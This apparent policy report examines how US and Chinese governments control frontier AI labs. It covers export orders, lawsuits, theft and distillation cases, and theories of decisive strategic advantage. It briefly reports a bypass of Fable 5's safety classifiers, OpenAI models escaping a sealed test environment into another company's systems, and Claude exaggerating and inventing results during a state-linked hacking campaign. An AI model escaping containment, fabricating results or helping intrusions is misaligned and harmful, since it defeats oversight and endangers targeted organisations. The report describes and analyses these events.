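China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Another article requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights, but a company that considered a request excessive would have few places to challenge it. American writers often cite this law as proof that Beijing can obtain any Chinese lab's weights on demand. They are roughly right about the legal power, but the law isn't evidence that anyone has used it. No public case shows Chinese agencies obtaining a lab's model this way, though the absence of cases means little because such a request would be secret.

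Military-civil fusion is a Chinese national strategy for sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. A commission under Xi Jinping has overseen it since 2017. The strategy operates largely through contracts, joint research and funding, so it makes military work by private labs more likely but does not prove that any particular lab does such work.

American agencies also have compulsory powers. Surveillance law lets them demand communications data from technology companies, often in secret, with a special court supervising some of the programmes. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies fill defence orders before other orders, and the government can demand information about an industry. Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. That is the clearest use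 of the act on AI labs so far, and it did not require them to supply models. It is doubtful whether a president could use the power to prioritise defence orders to make a lab train a system it had never offered to anyone.

The Pentagon pushed Anthropic out of defence work after the company refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, but the department wanted to use its Claude models for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that usually goes to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Defence contractors must now certify that they don't use Claude in their military work, as Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

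The Pentagon relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful because the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one but delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

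The court's reasoning could affect other labs, because every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use such training to block work it had agreed to do. If the ruling stands, a lab that wants military customers has a reason to let them set the limits on how its models are used.

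Yet the Pentagon did not get what it had asked for. Even if the whole $200 million had fallen within one year, it would have been about 0.4% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the May rate. Losing contractors' business may well cost Anthropic more, but other federal agencies can still buy Claude. Policy evidently differs across the government, since even the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model at the time.

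### Courts, legislatures, party discipline and staff

The San Francisco ruling is the best evidence that American courts restrain the government in this field. It also shows that they are slow, because it came about five months after the designation, and the Pentagon had been removing Claude in the meantime. Companies have less protection in foreign investment cases. Chinese law makes the outcome of a security review final, so Manus and Meta could not challenge the order in court. American law also bars courts from overturning a president's decision to block a foreign purchase, although a company can insist on fair procedure.

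Congress restrains the president mainly by not passing laws. OpenAI's 5% stake and a mandatory review of models would probably each need a new law. The administration sent Congress a legislative framework on AI in March 2026, but it had not become law by June. Presidents have instead used executive orders, which are quick to issue and just as easy for a successor to cancel. Biden's reporting rules lasted 15 months and ended when the presidency changed hands.

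China's leaders don't face that kind of election, and the national legislature does not obstruct them. Party discipline restrains the officials below them, who, Luo and colleagues found, now win promotion by strictly enforcing central policy. This discipline can sometimes help a company, for example if a city official wants something that Beijing has forbidden. But it hurts a company that faces an order from Beijing itself, because no local patron will risk a career to soften the order.

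Both governments depend on researchers they can't easily replace, but this constrains China's government less. If an American president seized a lab, its best researchers might be working for a competitor within a month. Chinese officials can stop researchers from leaving the country, which keeps their knowledge in China but can't make them inventive. Talented students can also see that they will lose the freedom to leave if they succeed.

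### How much the companies still decide

There is a good case that the companies decide the direction of AI development in both countries. Liang decided that DeepSeek would pursue AGI, turned investors away for years and then dictated terms to some of the largest companies in China. He told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. In Washington, industry leaders reportedly got an executive order postponed, and Altman proposed the terms on which the government might own part of his company. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to write the safety standards they are expected to follow.

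Companies may look free only because they do what officials want before being asked. DeepSeek's pursuit of AGI suits Beijing, and OpenAI's talk of sharing its profits suited a US president who favours taking shares in companies. Conflicts between companies and governments are a better test of that freedom, and governments have won most of the recorded ones. Meta was ordered to give up Manus, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6, and Anthropic lost its defence business.

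In all three cases, a government stopped a sale, a launch or a contract. Neither government has told a frontier lab what to train in any published order. The Pentagon came closest when it pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of Claude, but Anthropic kept them and gave up the Pentagon as a customer. A Chinese lab that received such a demand might not be able to avoid it by giving up a customer or challenge it in court, and the public would probably never learn how the lab responded.

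## Cases of governments cutting off foreign access to AI

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and by midnight nobody could use them. The US government had never before applied export controls to a running AI model. The Chinese government has since drafted controls that work quite differently.

### Eighteen days in June

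Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5. Separate programs called classifiers look for requests to Fable 5 about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

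Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. According to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

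Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order covered everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as it wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address doesn't reveal a customer's nationality, and many people use the models through other companies' products without dealing with Anthropic directly.

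On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But a week later Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Foreign organisations in Anthropic's defence programme therefore still had no access, even though the controls had been lifted.

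In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic's own, more specific list of commitments includes early government access to new models and their safeguards, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. The president's order of 2 June had made early access voluntary, but four weeks later Anthropic promised it while trying to get its product back on sale. The promise partly formalised existing practice, since the company had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

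### From chips to weights to a running service

American export controls on AI began with chips. The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints such as chips, because enforcement relies on tracking goods by serial number. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the controls to model weights. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations but exempted open-weight models, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main obligations took effect.

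Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its outputs and access to it. The weights fit export law best, since they are a file that can cross a border. But ordinary users never receive them. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the server and only text travels. Controlling the weights would therefore affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards. The outputs might also fall under export law, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and attack code could be such information. The June order went furthest, covering any access to the model.

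That is also the weakest legal ground, because the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The department's best reply is probably that a foreign lab can extract some of the technology by asking a model enough questions, a technique called distillation. A comparison in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* weakens this argument. Showing a program's source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export, but handing over the machine-readable version does not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. To justify the order, the letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in particular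 countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadians.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The order ended a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the department to ask whether officials had consulted other agencies and the public as required. In July the head of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The power therefore remains largely untested. The November rule on rented computing avoids the problem by attaching the licence requirement to the chips.

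### Effects on users and allies

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, some early adopters lost the model in the middle of a task, usually with no remedy under their contracts. Others may have been using it without knowing, because some business software switches automatically to a supplier's latest model, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The order would have done far more damage if it had come a year after release or covered all of Anthropic's models.

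The political reaction was much bigger than the practical loss. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The EU was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Britain was already a member, and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access like everyone else. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, describes the cut-off as a further step towards normalising such measures.

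Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain for putting AI safety rules ahead of building its own capacity. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race. She suggested smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries.

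### A security measure or an arbitrary one

The case for the order is that officials had to act before they could be certain. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless describes this view in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* as stopping the possible export first and settling the technical argument later. If the bypass had unlocked Mythos 5's hacking abilities, each day of delay would have helped attackers. An export order was probably the fastest legal tool available, which may explain why it singled out foreigners even though an American criminal could have done the same harm. The order also got results, since Anthropic had a new classifier in place within three weeks. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests.

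The case against the order is that foreigners could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic gave the task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 did not deny them anything that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic stood to gain a lot from this result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

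Other facts make the order look arbitrary too. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. Fortune (2026) describes the result as a licensing regime that officials deny having and whose rules they apparently improvise. There may be a better justification, since Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. But Anthropic says the letter contained no details of the security concern. The public evidence gives much stronger support for a general worry about the models' hacking ability, which Anthropic shared, than for treating this particular bypass as an emergency.

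Critics also argue that the cut-off will drive customers to China. CEPA, a think tank, expects European and Asian buyers to look for less erratic suppliers, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* makes a similar prediction. Lower prices add to the appeal of Chinese models. According to Gordon (2026), Fable 5 cost $50 per million tokens of output, about 14 times as much as DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48. But Chinese models were already cheaper and gaining users before June, so a later rise in their use wouldn't prove that the order caused it. Many worried customers will probably keep buying the best American model and hold a Chinese one in reserve, which would barely change sales figures.

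### China's talks and draft rules

In June and early July, China's commerce ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The report relies on three unnamed people. Officials discussed both closed and open-weight models, and one source said they also considered treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

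Legal experts had already proposed a tiered system at a round table in May, according to a summary in a journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file them, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or inside China.

The official draft of 16 October is milder. It lists 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters, and the ministries took comments until 15 November. A company would need permission to transfer a listed technology abroad or install it on overseas servers. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use controlled models through apps, websites and programming interfaces (which let other software send requests to a model). That explanation comes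 from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. The same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them for use overseas. The registration changed little for DeepSeek's users, who were already all over the world, but it shows that officials are recording what leaves the country before the final list takes effect.

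| Rule | Using the service from abroad | Moving a copy abroad | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| American rule on weights, January 2025 (dropped) | Free | Licence for the most powerful closed models | Free |
| American order to Anthropic, June 2026 (lifted) | Licence | Licence | Did not arise, as the models are closed |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Free | Licence for listed technologies | Automatic licence |

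The Chinese draft looks more generous to foreign users than the American order, but it leaves app access unrestricted, which is the kind a government can most easily cut off later. Foreign users could lose an app overnight but would keep any model they had already downloaded. Open-weight releases can continue for now because their licences are automatic, but Beijing could stop them simply by ending automatic approval. Compliance Week similarly argues that China's 2023 rules already give the government most of what it would need to control releases.

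### Encryption, satellites and the Cold War committee

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with three earlier technologies that governments tried to control access to. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Knowledge of how to build it spread through academic papers and open-source software, companies lobbied against the rules, and the government had largely abandoned them by 2000.

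Encryption is a good precedent for open-weight models, which people can also copy for almost nothing, but a poor one for closed models, because labs keep their weights and much of their know-how secret. The mathematics of encryption had already been published. Encryption programs also ran on any home computer, while Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Controls that eventually fail can still hurt a country by denying it the technology for several years.

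Satellite navigation is the closest parallel to the June order. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia together spent tens of billions of dollars building Galileo and BeiDou and restoring GLONASS. The European governments were American allies and had never lost the GPS signal altogether, but they built Galileo because they could lose it.

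The comparison is a weaker guide to whether Europe could build its own frontier AI. A navigation system that gives a ship's position to within a few metres stays useful for decades, so a late builder can catch up. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. If that continued, a budget that pays for one leading training run today would pay for about an eightieth of one in five years. Growth may be slowing as power and capital run short, but even slower growth would keep raising the budget a latecomer needs. AI companies also need foreign customers' money, which gives those customers some influence that users of a free satellite signal never had.

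From 1949 to 1994, Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to agree on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc. Today's chip controls are similar, because several countries make the machines and parts, and the United States needs their help to keep them from China. COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, and America's allies helped write its lists. The June 2026 order differed in that it restricted access to Anthropic's models and cut off allies too. The United States did not need any other government's agreement, because the models were under American jurisdiction.

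### Options for dependent states

The cheapest reliable protection is to store open-weight models and own the chips to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Their price for a large cluster works out at $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so the 64 chips for one copy of Kimi K3 would cost $2 million to $3 million, and $100 million would buy 30 to 50 such sets. Adapting a model to a national language adds less than $10 million. Training specialists and paying for independent testing adds tens of millions a year.

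The supply of Chinese models depends partly on US policy. In July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restricting these models, an association representing 179 founders and companies argued for keeping access open. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, because a download site or hosting company can cut them off as easily as the original developer can. Storing one model doesn't guarantee access to the next, however, and users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

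A government can also negotiate for guaranteed access. It could ask for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies, which cost little money but usually require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology. A guarantee is hard to enforce against a government that cites national security, as Britain's experience in June suggests. European countries have some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in making the machines that print advanced chips, but withholding those machines would hurt ASML too.

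Smaller countries could afford a large cluster by pooling their money. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Ten countries splitting the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster would pay $300 million to $500 million each. A frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. The members would still need imported chips, and they would have to decide who goes first when capacity runs short. EU members already disagree about how far to favour European suppliers. Under the Commission's June proposals, only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement.

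The least realistic option is for a country to train a frontier model alone. A model at the late-2027 frontier may cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train, on top of the cost of the cluster, and the country would have to spend more on the next one. It would also need researchers whom American and Chinese labs already pay very well. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no country other than the United States and China is credibly on course to do it.

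### Why last year's model is a floor

Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, so a dependent state can count on having something close to last year's best model. Woodward and Rogoyski call this "a floor, not parity", because it guarantees the country a minimum capability but doesn't make it equal to a state with this year's model.

The difference matters most when an opponent has the newer model. Suppose last year's model can find 60 of the 100 flaws in a tax office's software, and this year's can find 90, including the same 60. If the defenders use the older model and repair all 60, an attacker with the newer one can still find 30 and needs only one. In British tests on a simulated company network, the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of an attack as the best model from 18 months earlier. If improvement continued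 at that rate, a year-old model would complete about 30% as many steps as a new one. That rate can't last on a test with a fixed number of steps, and the gap would be smaller on easier tasks.

Dependent states also benefit when others have access to the best models. If an American company uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in a widely used browser, users in every country get the update. This benefit does not extend to software written for a single country, such as its tax office's system.

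Much defensive security work doesn't need a frontier model. An older one can sort through security logs, review code and rank repairs by urgency. Most successful break-ins still exploit unpatched software, default passwords and other basic failings. Woodward and Rogoyski think fixing these failings would almost certainly give a government with little money more protection today than training a model would.

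## Investigations of theft, copying and misuse across borders

A state can benefit from a frontier system that it did not build and has no permission to use. Its agents can steal model weights or designs, its companies can train their own models on the system's outputs, and its hackers can use the service like any other customer. American prosecutors, agencies and labs have accused people in China of stealing designs, copying outputs and misusing a service. One accusation went to a public trial, but for some others the accusers have released few of the underlying records.

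### The trial of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal account, and in December 2023, shortly before resigning, he downloaded them to his own computer. The files described the chips, networking hardware and software that let Google run thousands of chips as one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Files like these could help a rival build a better data centre but would not give it a trained model.

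Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's announcement mentions only "more than two thousand pages", probably because that figure covers only the material containing trade secrets.

While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyer said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence also denied that the files were legally trade secrets.

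In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Their main evidence of this was Ding's application to a state-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled bodies. But Ding's dealings with the state began in autumn 2023, months after the uploads they charged him over.

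In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions but left his theft convictions in place. The judge found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had merely developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

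In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related firms. It said MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing and said nobody had contacted it beforehand. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The State Department did not have to prove MiraclePlus's role to a jury, so the sanctions are much weaker evidence than the theft convictions.

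### Whether labs could keep a state out

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security by the attackers a lab could probably stop. A lab at level one can stop amateurs, and a lab at level two can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. At level three, it can stop criminal gangs and insiders. At level four, it can stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and at level five, it can stop most of their top-priority operations.

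Ding was a level-three threat, an employee with no proven state support, and he copied files for about a year. His case is weak evidence about labs today, because it began in 2022 and labs presumably guard weights more closely than design documents. More recently, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who ran the test for inadequate isolation. The escape differs from a break-in by a thief, but OpenAI had believed that the environment was sealed.

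Labs don't publish enough about their defences for outsiders to place them on RAND's scale. On this evidence, it would be surprising if any of them could reliably stop a top-priority operation by China, Russia or the United States. A successful theft might also stay secret for years, because the owner still has the original file and nobody records the copy at a border. Mismatched trade records, by contrast, give some idea of how many chips are smuggled.

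### The distillation advisory

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the American civilian cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models through distillation. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the six have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

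The American labs had made similar accusations in February. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

Some of the advisory's claims are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the two American models came out that August and September. The agencies may mean later updates of DeepSeek's models. They also say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 18 days when Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, so the data probably helped only with the last stages of training. The advisory is therefore a poor guide to how much copying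 contributed to each model, though these discrepancies don't clear either company.

Chinese officials deny wrongdoing and defend distillation. The embassy in Washington called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators described distillation as a standard way to develop AI. An American official told Reuters that the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments (investigation carried by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). The three American agencies also accept distillation as a legitimate technique, so the dispute is about permission and scale.

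The evidence of Chinese state involvement is weak here too. The agencies say only that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. Any government might promote a standard technique for that reason. Neither finding shows that officials ordered the companies to copy American models or received the results.

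### How much of China's progress comes from copying

An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. IFP's estimate that distillation halves the American lead falls between these two views.

The amount of copied text can't settle the argument, because a model can learn a lot from a few good examples. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, shared among three companies. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they contained 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models further. A Chinese lab short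 of chips can pay once for a difficult answer and reuse it many times.

A model trained on another model's answers learns to give the same answers. If the training worked perfectly, the copy would match the original on those tasks, including its errors. A developer that copies several models can do slightly better. Suppose one American model scores 90 in mathematics and 70 in coding, and another scores 70 and 90. A copy that retains 95% of the better score in each subject would score 85.5 in both. That is higher than either original's average of 80, but lower than the best score in each subject.

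To get ahead of the American models, a developer that copies them has to do its own research. It can train its model on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing software that must pass a test, and reward solutions that the American models never found. Any lead would then come from its own chips and ideas. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

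Copiers also have to wait for a model's release. If American labs keep their best models in-house for two months, as ChinaTalk estimates, even an instant and perfect copy of a released model would be two months behind. After almost two years of alleged copying, the best Chinese models are still months behind. That is consistent with distillation helping a follower keep up, but it doesn't rule out that a company which also does original research could overtake the leaders.

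American labs can make copying their models less useful. The agencies advise labs to alter answers slightly when they suspect distillation, and providers can also switch suspected copiers to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that better defences would leave companies that rely on copying in a precarious position, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. These defences could also affect innocent customers. A hospital in India that used a model heavily around the clock might appear to be copying it and get worse answers without knowing why.

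### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its Claude coding agent against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's government consistently denies sponsoring hacking. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded.

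If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in theory run five to ten times as many operations. The actual gain was probably smaller, because the hackers had to check Claude's work after it exaggerated findings and invented some results. Independent analysts noted that the tools were mostly unsophisticated and open source, and that the new element was the volume of automated work. Woodward and Rogoyski call the campaign the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous attack at scale outside a laboratory.

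The group rented access to Claude but never controlled it. Every request went to an American company that could read it, warn the targets and close the accounts, which is a serious drawback for a spy agency. The group would now have less reason to take that risk, because it could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its own machines.

### The accusers' interests and the missing cases

Most of these accusations come from people who could gain from them. American labs compete with the Chinese companies they accuse. Woodward and Rogoyski count warnings about dangerous AI among the ways labs promote themselves, though this does not make Anthropic's account false. CISA's acting director said openly that distillation threatens to close the gap with American companies. The State Department has told its diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments, according to TechRadar, and those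 governments are potential customers for Chinese models.

In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The theft convictions are still the firmest of these findings, because they were reached at trial and the judge let them stand, though he was willing to overturn the rest. Anthropic's disclosure is the next firmest, since the company had direct access to the accounts involved, but outsiders can't check how it identified the Chinese state.

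Public cases give a misleading picture of who spies on whom. American courts and companies disclose a lot, while a Chinese lab that found American hackers in its network might tell only Beijing. American agencies do break into foreign technology companies. In 2014, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had entered Huawei's servers. The NSA's reported use of Mythos against Chinese networks has a similar purpose to the 2025 campaign, except that Anthropic was a willing supplier.

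### How exclusive a private lead is

A lab has much firmer control over its newest model than over the abilities that the model has shown to be possible.

| Route | What a foreign state could gain | What the lab can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The whole model, for as long as it likes | Build a better one |
| Stolen designs | Help in building its own systems | Keep its lead in chips and staff |
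| Copied outputs | Some of the model's skills, after a delay | Block or mislead the copier |
| Misused service | Use of the model until the lab notices | Read the requests and close the account |

Only stolen weights would immediately give another state an equal system, and that state would still need chips to run it. The United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, so it could run about seven copies of the same model for every Chinese copy if both countries used the same share of their chips.

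A private American lead therefore probably means exclusive control for several months at a time, as long as nobody has secretly taken the weights. The lead is most secure while the lab keeps the model to itself, and it weakens once customers can use the model. Legal restrictions on access do little to protect the lead from a determined rival. The June order cut off British and French customers who had paid for Fable 5, but it would not have stopped a spy who already had a copy of the weights.

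## Theories of what a rival state's control would lead to

If rivals can copy most of a lead in AI within months, the lead matters most when its holder can do something irreversible in that time. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay from *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the holder could. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage.

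### From a small lead to a decisive one

The argument's conclusion follows only if four claims are all true: AI speeds up AI research, a small lead grows, the leader turns that lead into military, cyber and economic power, and nobody else can respond in time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) illustrates the speed-up with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. A lab running 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers. If that made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The best objection is that a million researchers would have to share the same chips, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run that takes months. The example already allows for much of this by assuming that a million extra workers bring only a tenfold speed-up. Many specialists find such speeds plausible.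 In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Faster research would widen a small lead, at least for a while. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its research becomes ten times as fast, and the follower reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader has made five years' worth of progress at the old pace, so the gap in ability is ten times what it was. The follower is still six months behind in time but now moves just as fast, so the gap in ability keeps widening only if research keeps accelerating.

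A trailing state could catch up sooner by copying. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion unless American labs become much more secure. Easier theft would make any lead less likely to last.

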